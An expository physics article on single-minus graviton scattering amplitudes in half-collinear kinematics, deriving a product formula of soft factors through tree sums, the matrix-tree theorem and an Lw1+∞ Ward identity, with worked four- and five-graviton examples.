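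Changing the momenta changes the sizes of the brackets in M and can also switch a step function on or off. A step function switches only when one of the ratios changes sign, which requires [ij] = 0 for two gravitons or [A,B] = 0 for two groups. These conditions define walls that divide the half-collinear momenta into chambers.

If all the ω's in A and B are positive, [A,B] = 0 means that the two groups have the same ω-weighted average z̃. With four gravitons, momentum conservation reduces every group condition to a condition on a single bracket, since, for instance, [1,23] = −[14]. Group conditions that don't reduce this way, such as [12,3] = 0, first appear with five gravitons.

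Inside a chamber, every step function is fixed at 0 or 1 and every |[uv]| is either [uv] or −[uv], so M is a polynomial in the square brackets. A vertex with A arguments contributes A − 1 brackets. These add up to n − 2 over a whole rooted tree, so each term in the polynomial is a product of n − 2 brackets.

The four-graviton example shows how the polynomial changes from chamber to chamber. In it, ω remains (1, 1, 1, −3), gravitons 1 and 3 are fixed at z̃ = 0 and z̃ = 5, and graviton 2 is at a variable position z̃ = x. Momentum conservation then puts graviton 4 at z̃ = (5 + x)/3.

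| Position of graviton 2 | M | Bracket that vanishes at the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| x < −5 | x² − 10x | [14] |
| −5 < x < 0 | 25 − 10x | [12] |
| 0 < x < 2.5 | 25 − x² | [24] |
| 2.5 < x < 5 | 10x − x² | [23] |
| 5 < x < 10 | 10x − 25 | [34] |
| x > 10 | x² − 25 | None |

The original example is x = 1, where M = 24. At x = 2.5, the polynomials on both sides equal 18.75, but the slope changes from −5 to 5. M has a kink but no jump at each wall. The stripped gluon amplitude, by contrast, is constant within each chamber and can jump at the walls.

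Guevara and colleagues allow that M may be singular or discontinuous at walls, but the jumps cancel at an ordinary wall for any number of gravitons. At [uv] = 0, the factor |[uv]| vanishes just as the step function switches. At a group wall [A,B] = 0, every tree in V or V̄ with a single edge from A to B can jump. For fixed trees on A and B, the jumps are proportional to [uv], where u and v are the ends of the connecting edge. The other step functions do not depend on u and v there, because λ̃_A and λ̃_B are parallel, so the jumps add up to a multiple of Σ[uv] = [A,B], which is zero at the wall.

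### Permutation invariance

M does not depend on which graviton has negative helicity. The helicities affect the prefactor, and once it is removed, M is symmetric in all n gravitons. This symmetry is obvious in the closed form for four gravitons. In the recursion, graviton n plays a different role from the others, so only the symmetry among the positive-helicity gravitons is easy to see. Swapping the ends of an edge reverses the signs of both [uv] and [A_e,B_e], so their ratio stays the same.

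The four-graviton example provides a test if the momenta stay the same but graviton 1 has the negative helicity. The Cayley trees then connect gravitons 2, 3 and 4. The tree 2–3–4 contributes 36 to V̄, 3–2–4 contributes 12 to V, and 2–4–3 contributes nothing. The amplitude is M = 36 − 12 = 24, as before, although V is no longer zero.

The same test for five gravitons also checks the blocks. Take

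λ̃ = (1, 0), (1, 2), (1, 3), (1, 8), (−4, −13)

which add up to zero. If graviton 5 has negative helicity, V̄(1,2,3,4) = 455 and every V vanishes, so M = 455. If graviton 1 has negative helicity instead, the vertices with four arguments are V̄ = 665 and V = 110. Of the four terms with a block of three, two are zero and the others subtract 10 and 90. The total is 665 − 110 − 100 = 455. Without the block terms, the two answers would disagree.

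### Trees and determinants for MHV gravitons

Cayley trees were already familiar from MHV amplitudes, whose formula is much simpler. In 2009, Nguyen, Spradlin and colleagues (2009), in *The Tree Formula for MHV Graviton Amplitudes*, proved that when gravitons n − 1 and n have negative helicity, the amplitude is ⟨n−1 n⟩⁶ times

Σ_trees ∏_edges [ab]/⟨ab⟩ × ∏_vertices (⟨a n−1⟩⟨a n⟩)^(deg(a) − 2)

up to the usual factor of i and the momentum delta function. The trees connect the n − 2 positive-helicity gravitons, and deg(a) is the number of edges at vertex a. There is one tree for four gravitons, three for five and 16 for six. According to Miller, Bern, Dixon, Perelstein and Rozowsky had an equivalent formula earlier, including a version in terms of Young tableaux, the diagrams of boxes used to describe permutations. In a note added to their paper, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this earlier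 version as a conjecture that their proof confirmed.

The tree formula does not require an ordering of the gravitons, which older MHV formulas imposed because they were derived from gluon amplitudes. It also makes soft limits easy to see. When one positive-helicity graviton becomes soft, only the trees where it is attached by a single edge survive, and removing this edge leaves a tree for the smaller amplitude. But the formula is inefficient for calculation. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it has (n − 2)ⁿ⁻⁴ terms, while an older formula in Mason and Skinner's form has only (n − 3)!.

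A determinant avoids the long sum. Hodges (2011), in *New expressions for gravitational scattering amplitudes*, simplified the MHV amplitudes for small numbers of gravitons. The graviton paper cites this work for the determinant, but the formula for any n appeared the following year, when Hodges (2012), in *A simple formula for gravitational MHV amplitudes*, introduced a symmetric n × n matrix with entries

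φᵢⱼ = [ij]/⟨ij⟩ for i ≠ j

The diagonal entry φᵢᵢ is minus the soft factor for adding graviton i to the others. Deleting any three rows and any three columns and taking the determinant gives the amplitude, up to a simple factor that depends on which rows and columns were deleted. This formula makes the symmetry among all n gravitons visible and reduces the calculation to about n³ arithmetic steps.

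The matrix-tree theorem connects the two formulas, as Feng and He showed in *Graphs, determinants and gravity amplitudes* (2012). Give every pair of vertices a weight wᵢⱼ. Form a matrix with −wᵢⱼ off the diagonal and, in each diagonal position, the sum of all weights at that vertex. After deleting one row and the matching column, the determinant equals the sum over all trees of the product of their edge weights. For three vertices with w₁₂ = a, w₂₃ = b and w₁₃ = c, deleting the third row and column gives

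(a + c)(a + b) − a² = ab + bc + ca

with one term for each tree. *Gravity Amplitudes from n-Space* (2012) uses the same theorem to prove the MHV formulas equivalent. Guevara, Himwich and Miller (2025), in *Generating Hodges' Graviton MHV Formula with an $Lw_{1+\infty}$ Ward Identity*, write the determinant as a sum over forests of three separate trees, and recover the formula of Nguyen and colleagues by a particular choice of reference spinors.

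The theorem requires the weight of an edge to depend only on the two vertices it joins. The weights in MHV amplitudes and T(S) meet this condition, but those in V and V̄ do not, because their step functions depend on how the edge divides the whole tree. In the four-graviton example, the edge between gravitons 1 and 2 has ratio 6 in the tree 1–2–3 and ratio −3 in the tree 2–1–3. Its step function in V̄ is 1 in the first tree and 0 in the second, so no single weight w₁₂ works for both trees.

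Guevara and colleagues conclude that this dependence on the whole tree rules out a simple determinant like Hodges's for general half-collinear momenta. Strictly, it rules out only a direct use of the matrix-tree theorem, and some other compact formula may exist. *Gravity Amplitudes From Double Bonus Relations* (2023) notes that Hodges's determinant is limited to MHV amplitudes, so it doesn't guarantee a counterpart for other helicities. In the decay region, however, the step functions no longer depend on the rest of the tree, and the theorem applies again.

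## The product formula in the decay region

Two conditions on the λ̃ spinors define the decay region, where the general recursion reduces to a product of n − 2 sums. The first condition is that some frame exists in which

ωₙ < 0 and ω₁, …, ωₙ₋₁ > 0

In this frame graviton n comes in and the others go out, so the process looks like a decay. Since z̃ₙ is then the ω-weighted average of the outgoing z̃'s, there is at least one outgoing graviton on each side of z̃ₙ. The second condition is that there is exactly one above it:

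z̃ⱼ < z̃ₙ < z̃ₙ₋₁ for j = 1, …, n − 2

Guevara and colleagues call graviton n − 1 the outlier.

### One ingoing graviton and one outlier

The first condition requires only that such a frame exist, because in Klein space a change of frame can turn an outgoing graviton into an ingoing one. In their gluon paper, Guevara and colleagues state the condition geometrically. If each λ̃ is drawn as an arrow from the origin of a plane, there must be a straight line through the origin with λ̃ₙ on one side and all the other arrows on the other. A change of frame is a linear map of this plane and takes one such line to another, so whether the condition holds does not depend on the frame.

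The second condition doesn't depend on the frame either. Since [an] = ωₐωₙ(z̃ₐ − z̃ₙ) and ωₙ is negative, [an] is positive when z̃ₐ < z̃ₙ and negative when z̃ₐ > z̃ₙ. The condition is therefore that [n−1 n] is negative and the other n − 2 brackets [an] are positive, and brackets are the same in every frame. In the picture with arrows, the outlier is alone on one side of the line along λ̃ₙ.

The formula also holds for an outlier below z̃ₙ. Reversing the sign of every z̃ reverses the sign of every bracket, but M contains only absolute values and ratios of brackets, so it stays the same. Reversing the sign of every λ̃ changes no brackets. The same formula therefore describes n − 1 ingoing gravitons that merge into one. *Single-Minus Graviton Amplitudes from Matrix Theory* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) uses this version.

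### Why V vanishes

In the general formula, V includes only the Cayley trees whose ratios [A_e,B_e]/[uv] are all negative, and V̄ includes only those whose ratios are all positive. If all the gravitons in a tree are outgoing, at least one ratio is positive, so V is zero.

To see this, write ω_A for the total ω of a group A and z̃_A for its weighted average. Then

[A,B] = ω_Aω_B(z̃_A − z̃_B),  [uv] = ωᵤωᵥ(z̃ᵤ − z̃ᵥ)

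All these ω's are positive, so the ratio for an edge is positive when the end with the higher z̃ belongs to the group with the higher average. This condition can fail at some edges, but Guevara and colleagues use a weighted-variance identity to show that it holds for at least one.

One can get such an identity from the earlier one for the squared momentum, P_S² = Σ ⟨uv⟩[A_e,B_e]. Its proof used only the fact that ⟨uv⟩ is a difference, zᵤ − zᵥ, so it also works with z̃ in place of z:

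Σ_edges (z̃ᵤ − z̃ᵥ)[A_e,B_e] = Σ_pairs ωᵢωⱼ(z̃ᵢ − z̃ⱼ)²

The right-hand side is positive unless all the z̃'s are equal. When it is positive, at least one term on the left is also positive, and for that edge [A_e,B_e] has the same sign as [uv]. That edge's step function in V is then zero, so the whole tree contributes zero. For example, in the earlier table for four gravitons, the tree 2–1–3 has a ratio of −3 at one edge but 9/5 at the other.

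Guevara and colleagues interpret the corresponding result for gluons as a causality condition and compare it to the largest-time equation of time-ordered perturbation theory.

### Only single gravitons remain

A block of outgoing gravitons has a positive total ω, so V also vanishes when its arguments are blocks. The preamplitude of three or more outgoing gravitons is a sum of terms that each contain a V, so it is zero, and the preamplitude of a pair is zero anyway. In the formula for M, only the division into blocks of one graviton survives:

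M = V̄(1, …, n−1)

For five gravitons, this leaves 16 of the original 44 terms.

So far the argument has used only the first condition. For gluons this condition is enough, because V̄ comes from a single chain in the colour order. For gravitons V̄ is still a sum over all Cayley trees, and the outlier condition simplifies this sum.

### Increasing trees

When an edge is removed, the outgoing gravitons split into A_e and B_e. Momentum conservation gives λ̃_B = −λ̃ₙ − λ̃_A for these two groups, and therefore

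[A_e,B_e] = [n,A_e]

This bracket is negative if the average z̃ of A_e is below z̃ₙ and positive if it is above. If A_e does not contain the outlier, all its members are below z̃ₙ, so their average is too and the bracket is negative. If A_e contains the outlier, all the members of B_e are below z̃ₙ, so the average of A_e must be above z̃ₙ to balance them and the bracket is positive.

Now number the other outgoing gravitons in order of z̃, so that

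z̃₁ < z̃₂ < … < z̃ₙ₋₂ < z̃ₙ < z̃ₙ₋₁

With this numbering, [uv] is negative whenever u < v. For an edge with u < v, let A_e be the group that contains u. The ratio is positive exactly when the outlier is in the group that contains v.

A tree therefore contributes to V̄ only if the end of each edge with the higher label is the one nearer to vertex n − 1. If we treat n − 1 as the root, the labels rise along every path to the root. Guevara and colleagues call these increasing trees, and

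M = Σ_increasing trees ∏_edges |[uv]|

In the earlier four-graviton example, graviton 3 is the root. The trees 1–2–3 and 1–3–2 are increasing and contributed 4 and 20, respectively. The tree 2–1–3 contributed nothing because the path from vertex 2 to the root first goes down to vertex 1.

### From a sum to a product

In a rooted tree, the parent of a non-root vertex is the next vertex on its path to the root. In an increasing tree, the parent of vertex i is some j > i. Conversely, giving each vertex from 1 to n − 2 any parent with a higher label always produces an increasing tree. Labels rise from each vertex to its parent, so a path from parent to parent never revisits a vertex and must end at the root, n − 1.

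The vertices choose independently, so the sum over trees factorises:

M = ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ⁻² ([i+1 i] + [i+2 i] + … + [n−1 i])

Multiplying out the product means taking one bracket from each factor, which amounts to choosing one parent for each vertex.

Guevara and colleagues evaluate the sum with the directed matrix-tree theorem, which GPT-5.2 Pro used in the calculation. Unlike in the version used for MHV amplitudes, the edges are arrows, with a weight wᵢⱼ for the arrow from i to j. The diagonal entry in row i of the matrix sums the weights of only the arrows that leave i. After the root's row and column are removed, the determinant sums over only the trees whose arrows all point towards the root.

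The theorem applies here because each arrow's weight now depends only on its two ends. Arrows run only from lower to higher labels, with weight [ji], so every matrix entry below the diagonal is zero. The determinant is therefore the product of the diagonal entries, which are the sums in the formula for M.

### The result in terms of soft factors

The formula above uses a particular order of the gravitons, but momentum conservation gives a version that doesn't. For any graviton a, the brackets [aj] with all the others add up to zero. If a is one of the first n − 2 gravitons, [aj] is positive for j < a and for j = n, and negative for the outgoing gravitons with higher labels. The positive terms and the negative terms have equal totals apart from the sign, so each total is half the sum of the absolute values:

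Sₐ = Σ_{j>a, j≠n} [ja] = Σ_{[aj]>0} [aj] = ½ Σ_{j≠a} |[aj]|

The stripped amplitude is then

M = ∏ₐ₌₁ⁿ⁻² Sₐ

The product formula holds for all (n − 2)! orders of the gravitons below z̃ₙ. Sₐ is the soft factor of graviton a. The ingoing graviton and the outlier have no factors of their own, but their brackets appear in the other gravitons' factors. The product also follows from the infinite-dimensional Lw₁₊∞ symmetry.

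With the delta functions restored, the full amplitude in the frame λᵢ = (1, zᵢ) is

𝓜ₙ = i²⁻ⁿ × ∏ₐ₌₁ⁿ⁻² (Σ_{[aj]>0} [aj]) × δ(⟨1n⟩)…δ(⟨n−1 n⟩) × δ²(λ̃₁ + … + λ̃ₙ)

### Five gravitons

Take five gravitons with

ω = (1, 1, 1, 1, −4),  z̃ = (0, 1, 2, 9, 3)

The average of the outgoing z̃'s is 12/4 = 3, as momentum conservation requires, and only graviton 4 is above it. The ω's of the outgoing gravitons all equal 1, so each bracket between two of them is a difference of z̃'s. The three factors are

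S₁ = 1 + 2 + 9 = 12
S₂ = 1 + 8 = 9
S₃ = 7

and M = 12 × 9 × 7 = 756. The same steps give 6 × 4 = 24 for the earlier four-graviton example.

The sum over increasing trees has the same value. Graviton 4 is the root, so graviton 1 has three possible parents, graviton 2 has two, and graviton 3 has one.

| Parent of 1 | Parent of 2 | Parent of 3 | Product of edge factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 × 1 × 7 = 7 |
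| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 × 8 × 7 = 56 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 × 1 × 7 = 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 × 8 × 7 = 112 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 9 × 1 × 7 = 63 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 |

These six products add up to 756, and the other ten Cayley trees on four vertices contribute zero. For the directed matrix-tree theorem, deleting the fourth row and column of the matrix leaves the rows (12, −1, −2), (0, 9, −1) and (0, 0, 7), whose determinant is again 12 × 9 × 7 = 756.

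For positive terms only, the third factor is [31] + [32] + [35] = 2 + 1 + 4 = 7, which agrees with the direct sum.

The saving grows quickly with the number of gravitons. For ten gravitons, 40,320 of the 4,782,969 Cayley trees are increasing, but the product uses only the 36 brackets between pairs of outgoing gravitons.

### Walls and edges

Inside the decay region, M still has kinks where two gravitons below z̃ₙ change places. For instance, the term |[12]| in S₁ and S₂ has a kink where [12] passes through zero. At a kink, the first derivative jumps, and a delta function appears only in the second derivative. The matrix-theory paper also describes a jump in the first derivative, but the introduction to the graviton paper places a delta function there.

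The group walls of the general formula, by contrast, have no effect here. The five-graviton example lies on one of them, because the average z̃ of gravitons 1 and 3 is 1, the same as the z̃ of graviton 2, so [13,2] = 0. Only step functions in V(1,2,3) change at this wall, and V(1,2,3) is zero on both sides. Guevara and colleagues conclude that each order of the z̃'s corresponds to a single chamber with one polynomial. In *Gluons and Knots*, Guevara (2026) finds that many walls in the general gluon formula are also spurious.

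At the edge of the decay region, the product can shrink to a single term. Suppose that the λ̃ spinors of gravitons 1 to n − 2 are all parallel. The brackets between them vanish, and only the tree that joins each of them directly to the outlier survives:

M = ∏ₐ₌₁ⁿ⁻² |[n−1 a]|

In their matrix-theory paper, Guevara and colleagues derive this case independently by sending one graviton through a plane wave made of the other n − 2. Expanding to first order in each graviton of the wave gives both the product and the collinear delta functions.

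The same paper reproduces the full product from a matrix model that physicists conjecture to be equivalent to M-theory, an eleven-dimensional theory that includes gravity. In this model, M is proportional to an index, a signed count of supersymmetric states of a network of strings. For momenta in the decay region, one can take the network apart one string at a time, and each step contributes an integer proportional to one of the Sₐ.

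### Four gravitons are always covered

With four gravitons and suitably chosen labels, the product formula gives M for all half-collinear momenta away from the walls. The labels can be chosen freely because M is the same whichever graviton has negative helicity.

We can find the ingoing graviton by placing the four λ̃ arrows end to end in order of direction. They form a convex quadrilateral, whose turning angles total 360°. Unless two opposite sides are parallel, which means a bracket is zero, some pair of neighbouring turning angles totals less than 180°. The three sides that meet at those two corners then fit in one half-plane, and the fourth side, which belongs to the ingoing graviton, points into the other, so the first condition holds. The second condition always holds, because exactly one of three z̃'s lies alone on one side of their average.

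The formula therefore gives all six polynomials in the earlier table, where graviton 2 moved along z̃ = x while gravitons 1 and 3 stayed at 0 and 5. For 0 < x < 2.5, graviton 3 is the outlier, and the factors are 5 + x and 5 − x, which multiply to 25 − x². For x > 10, graviton 2 is the outlier, and the factors are x + 5 and x − 5.

### Where the product fails

With five gravitons, the second condition can fail while the first still holds. Keep ω = (1, 1, 1, 1, −4) and take

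z̃ = (0, 2, 5, 9, 4)

Two outgoing gravitons now lie on each side of z̃₅ = 4. V still vanishes and M still equals V̄(1,2,3,4), but the sign of [5,A] no longer depends on a single graviton. The group {1, 4} has an average of 4.5, above z̃₅, while {1, 3} has an average of 2.5, below it. The step functions again depend on how each edge divides the tree. Eight of the 16 Cayley trees contribute, and their sum is M = 948. The values of ½ Σ |[aj]| for the outgoing gravitons are 16, 10, 8 and 20, so the product of any three is at least 1,280, which is larger than M.

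The first condition can fail too. Five λ̃ vectors of equal length that point like the sides of a regular pentagon add up to zero, so momentum is conserved. Neighbouring directions differ by 72°, so four consecutive ones span 216°, which is too wide for a half-plane. No line through the origin has four of the vectors on one side, and no frame has just one ingoing or one outgoing graviton. These momenta therefore lie outside the decay region for any choice of ingoing graviton or outlier.

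The general recursion still works for the pentagon. For vectors of length 1, numbered in order around the pentagon, the brackets between neighbours have absolute value sin 72° ≈ 0.951, and the others have absolute value sin 144° ≈ 0.588. The recursion gives V̄(1,2,3,4) ≈ 2.58 and V(1,2,3,4) ≈ 0.53, and the terms with a block of three gravitons subtract another 0.41. The total is

M = 5 |[12]| [13]² ≈ 1.64

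A product of three soft factors would give about 3.64.

Gluon amplitudes also become more complicated outside the decay region. The stripped gluon amplitude is always −1, 0 or 1 when a frame with one ingoing gluon exists. Guevara finds that it is 2 for the five pentagon vectors in the colour order that traces a five-pointed star. Stars with 2r + 1 points give the Catalan numbers 1, 2, 5, 14, … up to a sign, and these grow roughly like 4ʳ.

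## The same formula from an infinite-dimensional symmetry

Guevara and colleagues also derive the product formula without summing any diagrams. They use Lorentz transformations and translations to fix the three-graviton amplitude up to a constant. For more gravitons, they use a much larger symmetry, Lw₁₊∞. In the decay region, this symmetry and two further assumptions generate every single-minus amplitude from the three-graviton one.

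### Area-preserving maps of a plane

Take a plane with coordinates x and y. Any function f(x, y) defines a flow in which each point moves with velocity (∂f/∂y, −∂f/∂x). This velocity has zero divergence, so the flow can distort a shape but not change its area. Following two flows in different orders usually leads to different places, and the Poisson bracket measures the difference:

{f, g} = (∂f/∂x)(∂g/∂y) − (∂f/∂y)(∂g/∂x)

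The functions on the plane, with this bracket, form the algebra w₁₊∞. For gravitons, the most convenient functions are plane waves. If λ̃ = (a, b) labels the wave e(λ̃) = exp(iax + iby), then

{e(λ̃₁), e(λ̃₂)} = [12] e(λ̃₁ + λ̃₂)

The square bracket of two gravitons is thus also the coefficient in the algebra.

The L stands for "loop", meaning there is a separate copy of the algebra at every point of a loop, so each generator also depends on a position z. The labels λ̃ and z together specify a massless momentum in the frame λ = (1, z). Miller explains that each generator corresponds to a positive-helicity graviton, and acting with it on a self-dual spacetime adds that graviton to the spacetime.

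This symmetry goes back to Roger Penrose's 1976 solution of classical self-dual gravity. Penrose used twistor space, which consists of a plane for every direction of λ. For complex λ, these directions form a sphere. One can cut the sphere along its equator and glue the halves back together with an area-preserving map between the planes at each point of the equator. Trivial maps give flat spacetime, and other maps give curved ones. Adamo, Mason and Sharma (2021) state the underlying theorem in *Celestial $w_{1+\infty}$ Symmetries from Twistor Space*, which is that self-dual solutions of Einstein's vacuum equations correspond one-to-one with such deformations of twistor space.

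Choosing an area-preserving map at every point of the equator gives a loop of such maps, and Lw₁₊∞ comes from these loops. *Mapping SYK to the Sky* (2022) describes the algebra as already implicit in Penrose's original construction. In Klein space the directions of λ form a circle instead of a sphere, and *Gravity from holomorphic discs and celestial $Lw_{1+\infty}$ symmetries* (2022) uses this circle as the loop.

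These transformations generally turn a solution into a different spacetime, whereas a rotation gives the same solution seen from another angle. Adamo and colleagues therefore say that the transformations are not strictly symmetries. The transformations are closer to a way to generate new solutions from old ones, and Guevara and colleagues use them similarly to generate amplitudes.

### Soft theorems

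Lw₁₊∞ reappeared in 2021 in the study of low-energy gravitons. When the energy ω of one graviton goes to zero, the amplitude becomes a known factor times the amplitude without that graviton, a result called a soft theorem. The leading term is proportional to 1/ω, and further soft theorems give the terms that follow. Strominger (2021) explains in *$W_{1+\infty}$ and the Celestial Sphere* that any such linear relation between amplitudes can be recast as a symmetry with a conservation law. The leading theorem, for example, corresponds to supertranslations, which shift spacetime by a different amount in each direction of the sky. Bondi, van der Burg, Metzner and Sachs discovered these in 1962 while studying gravitational waves far from their source.

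The commutators of the symmetries behind the first few soft theorems are new symmetries. In *Holographic Symmetry Algebras for Gauge Theory and Gravity* (2021), Guevara, Himwich and colleagues worked out the infinite tower that results for positive-helicity gravitons. Strominger then found that rescaling the generators turns their complicated commutators into those of w₁₊∞. In this form, each level of the tower corresponds to polynomials in x and y of a single fixed degree.

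| Term in the soft expansion | Degree of the polynomials | What the symmetry includes |
|---|---|---|
| Leading, 1/ω | 1 | Translations and supertranslations |
| Subleading, ω⁰ | 2 | Lorentz transformations that act on λ̃ |
| Sub-subleading, ω | 3 | The first nonlinear maps of the plane |
| All later terms | 4 and above | Commutators of the generators above |

The degrees explain why three levels are enough to generate the rest. A Poisson bracket takes one derivative of each function, so polynomials of degrees a and b give one of degree a + b − 2. Polynomials of degrees 1 and 2 therefore never produce a degree above 2, but two cubics give a quartic, a cubic and a quartic give a quintic, and so on. Guevara, Himwich and colleagues conclude that the higher levels place no constraints on scattering beyond those of the first three.

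Strominger's result applies to tree amplitudes without a cosmological constant, and only to soft gravitons of positive helicity. If two soft gravitons have opposite helicities, the limit can depend on which energy goes to zero first. The restriction to positive helicity matters little for single-minus amplitudes, where only one graviton has negative helicity.

The soft theorems also hold outside self-dual gravity, unlike Penrose's construction. Miller traces this to the one-pair limit, where the factor [12]/⟨12⟩ appears and a single graviton with spinor λ̃₁ + λ̃₂ replaces gravitons 1 and 2. This is the multiplication rule for the plane waves, with an additional pole in z₁ − z₂. The remaining particles can have any helicity and can even be matter particles minimally coupled to gravity. *Topics in Celestial holography* (2026) therefore treats the algebra as a consistency test for any two-dimensional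 theory supposed to be equivalent to gravity in flat spacetime.

### The Ward identity for MHV amplitudes

The supersymmetric Ward identity in the old proof relates two amplitudes with the same number of particles, whereas the Lw₁₊∞ identity relates an amplitude with n gravitons to amplitudes with n − 1.

In *Generating Hodges' Graviton MHV Formula with an $Lw_{1+\infty}$ Ward Identity*, Guevara, Himwich and Miller proved such an identity for MHV amplitudes. Let s be one of the positive-helicity gravitons, and let M̃⁽ⁱ⁾ be the amplitude without s in which λ̃ᵢ + λ̃ₛ replaces λ̃ᵢ. In the frame λᵢ = (1, zᵢ),

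M̃ₙ = Σᵢ≠ₛ ([si]/⟨si⟩) M̃⁽ⁱ⁾

The sum includes the two negative-helicity gravitons. Using the identity to add one graviton at a time, starting from three, gives Hodges's determinant for any n.

The off-shell current at generic momenta obeys the same rule and gives a small example. For gravitons 1 and 2 the current is [12]/⟨12⟩. Adding graviton 3 gives

([13]/⟨13⟩) × ([12] + [32])/⟨12⟩ + ([23]/⟨23⟩) × ([12] + [13])/⟨12⟩

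With tᵢⱼ = [ij]/⟨ij⟩ as before, this simplifies to t₁₂t₂₃ + t₁₃t₂₃ + t₁₂t₁₃, the sum over the three Cayley trees.

The shift in the MHV identity doesn't conserve momentum. It keeps the sum of the λ̃ᵢ fixed but changes the sum of the zᵢλ̃ᵢ, since two massless momenta with different z do not add up to a massless one. Guevara, Himwich and Miller therefore have to remove the momentum delta function first and restore it at the end. Without the delta function, the expression for the amplitude is not unique, and the identity holds only for suitable expressions, such as Hodges's. This problem doesn't arise in the half-collinear regime, because momentum conservation there only requires the λ̃ᵢ to add up to zero, and the shift preserves their sum.

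### The half-collinear form

To apply the identity to single-minus amplitudes, Guevara and colleagues restore the iε, which adds the term −(i/2)|[si]| δ(⟨si⟩) to each factor [si]/⟨si⟩. This term supplies the extra collinear delta function that an additional graviton requires. It also supplies the extra factor of −i in i²⁻ⁿ. What remains is an identity for the stripped amplitude,

M = ½ Σᵢ≠ₛ |[si]| M⁽ⁱ⁾

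where M⁽ⁱ⁾ is the stripped amplitude without graviton s and with λ̃ᵢ + λ̃ₛ in place of λ̃ᵢ.

In the earlier four-graviton example, the spinors are λ̃₁ = (1, 0), λ̃₂ = (1, 1), λ̃₃ = (1, 5) and λ̃₄ = (−3, −6). For s = 1, the amplitude without graviton 1 has three gravitons, so it is the absolute value of the bracket between any two of them.

| Graviton that absorbs λ̃₁ | Size of [1i] | M⁽ⁱ⁾ | Product |
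|---|---|---|---|
| 2, which becomes (2, 1) | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 3, which becomes (2, 5) | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 4, which becomes (−2, −6) | 6 | 4 | 24 |

The identity gives M = ½(1×9 + 5×3 + 6×4) = 24, as expected. The products 9, 15 and 24 are |[12][34]|, |[13][24]| and |[14][23]|, so for four gravitons the identity is the closed form from the general recursion. It therefore holds for all half-collinear momenta of four gravitons.

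The first two products add up to 24, which equals the third. They have to balance because each factor also contains the ordinary pole [si]/⟨si⟩. The brackets [12] and [13] are negative and [14] is positive, so the coefficient of the pole is −9 − 15 + 24 = 0. If this coefficient were not zero, the amplitude would be nonzero with graviton 1 at a different z from the others.

### The shift as a soft expansion

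Replacing λ̃ᵢ by λ̃ᵢ + λ̃ₛ has the same effect as a Taylor series:

M⁽ⁱ⁾ = M + (λ̃ₛ·∂/∂λ̃ᵢ)M + ½(λ̃ₛ·∂/∂λ̃ᵢ)²M + …

where M on the right is the amplitude without graviton s. Since λ̃ₛ = ωₛ(1, z̃ₛ), each derivative adds a power of ωₛ. The first term gives the leading soft theorem, M → Sₛ × (amplitude without s), where Sₛ = ½Σ|[si]| is the soft factor. The later terms give the rest of the tower, and Guevara and colleagues identify the powers of λ̃ₛ·∂/∂λ̃ᵢ with the Lw₁₊∞ generators. The identity thus contains the soft theorems of every order at once.

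In this frame the leading term is proportional to ωₛ rather than the usual 1/ωₛ, because λ̃ₛ carries all of ωₛ. Dividing ωₛ equally between λₛ and λ̃ₛ multiplies the amplitude by ωₛ⁻² and restores the 1/ωₛ.

For example, let graviton 2 in the four-graviton case have λ̃₂ = ω₂(1, 1), while graviton 4 absorbs the change in momentum. The identity with s = 2 gives

M = ½(ω₂(5 + 4ω₂) + 4ω₂(5 + ω₂) + 3ω₂ × 5) = 20ω₂ + 4ω₂²

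The leading soft theorem gives 20ω₂ and the subleading one gives 4ω₂². There are no higher-order terms, so the total at ω₂ = 1 is again 24.

### Two assumptions and an induction

The first assumption is that the Ward identity holds for single-minus amplitudes. Guevara, Himwich and Miller had proved it only for MHV amplitudes.

The second assumption is that M is analytic inside the chamber, meaning a single convergent power series describes it near each point. The chamber consists of the decay-region momenta with one fixed order of the z̃'s. The assumption is not trivial, because some group walls run through the chamber and M could in principle be singular on those walls.

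The recursion shows that the group walls have no effect inside the chamber, which confirms the second assumption. It also gives the product formula. The proof below shows that this formula satisfies the Ward identity, so the first assumption is correct in the decay region as well.

The proof is by induction on the number of gravitons. For n = 3, the product has one factor, |[12]|, which is the known three-graviton amplitude. Suppose the formula holds for n − 1 gravitons, and add a graviton s with very small ωₛ. As before, gravitons 1 to n − 2 are in order of z̃, and graviton n − 1 is the outlier. We must show that the terms |[si]| M⁽ⁱ⁾ add up to 2M, where M is the product of all the Sₐ.

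For a graviton i above s in this order, the shift has a simple effect on each factor of the smaller amplitude:

- Sₐ for a < s recovers the term |[as]| that it lost when s was removed.
- Sₐ for s < a < i decreases by |[sa]|.
- Sᵢ increases by Rᵢ, the sum of |[sb]| over all b from i + 1 to n − 1.
- Sₐ for a > i does not change.

Guevara and colleagues use these changes to write each term as a difference:

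|[si]| M⁽ⁱ⁾ = Tᵢ₋₁ − Tᵢ

Tᵢ = Rᵢ × ∏ₐ<ₛ Sₐ × ∏ₛ<ₐ≤ᵢ (Sₐ − |[sa]|) × ∏ₐ>ᵢ Sₐ

In the sum of these terms from i = s + 1 to n − 1, everything cancels except Tₛ − Tₙ₋₁. The term Tₙ₋₁ is zero because no brackets are left in Rₙ₋₁. The Rₛ in Tₛ is the whole soft factor Sₛ, so Tₛ is the product of all the Sₐ. The gravitons above s therefore contribute exactly M.

The gravitons below s, together with graviton n, contribute another M. Their sum telescopes in the same way, with

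Uᵢ = (|[sn]| + |[1s]| + … + |[is]|) × ∏ₐ≤ᵢ Sₐ × ∏ᵢ<ₐ<ₛ (Sₐ − |[as]|) × ∏ₐ>ₛ Sₐ

Graviton n contributes U₀, and each graviton i below s adds Uᵢ − Uᵢ₋₁. These terms telescope to Uₛ₋₁. The first bracket in Uₛ₋₁ is Sₛ, so Uₛ₋₁ also equals M. Half the sum M + M is M, which completes the step.

The five-graviton example with ω = (1, 1, 1, 1, −4) and z̃ = (0, 1, 2, 9, 3) illustrates both sums. It has s = 2 and an amplitude of 756.

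| Graviton i | Size of [2i] | M⁽ⁱ⁾ | Product | As a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12 × 15 = 180 | 180 | T₂ − T₃ = 756 − 576 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 × 6 = 72 | 576 | T₃ − T₄ = 576 − 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 11 × 7 = 77 | 616 | U₀ = 616 |
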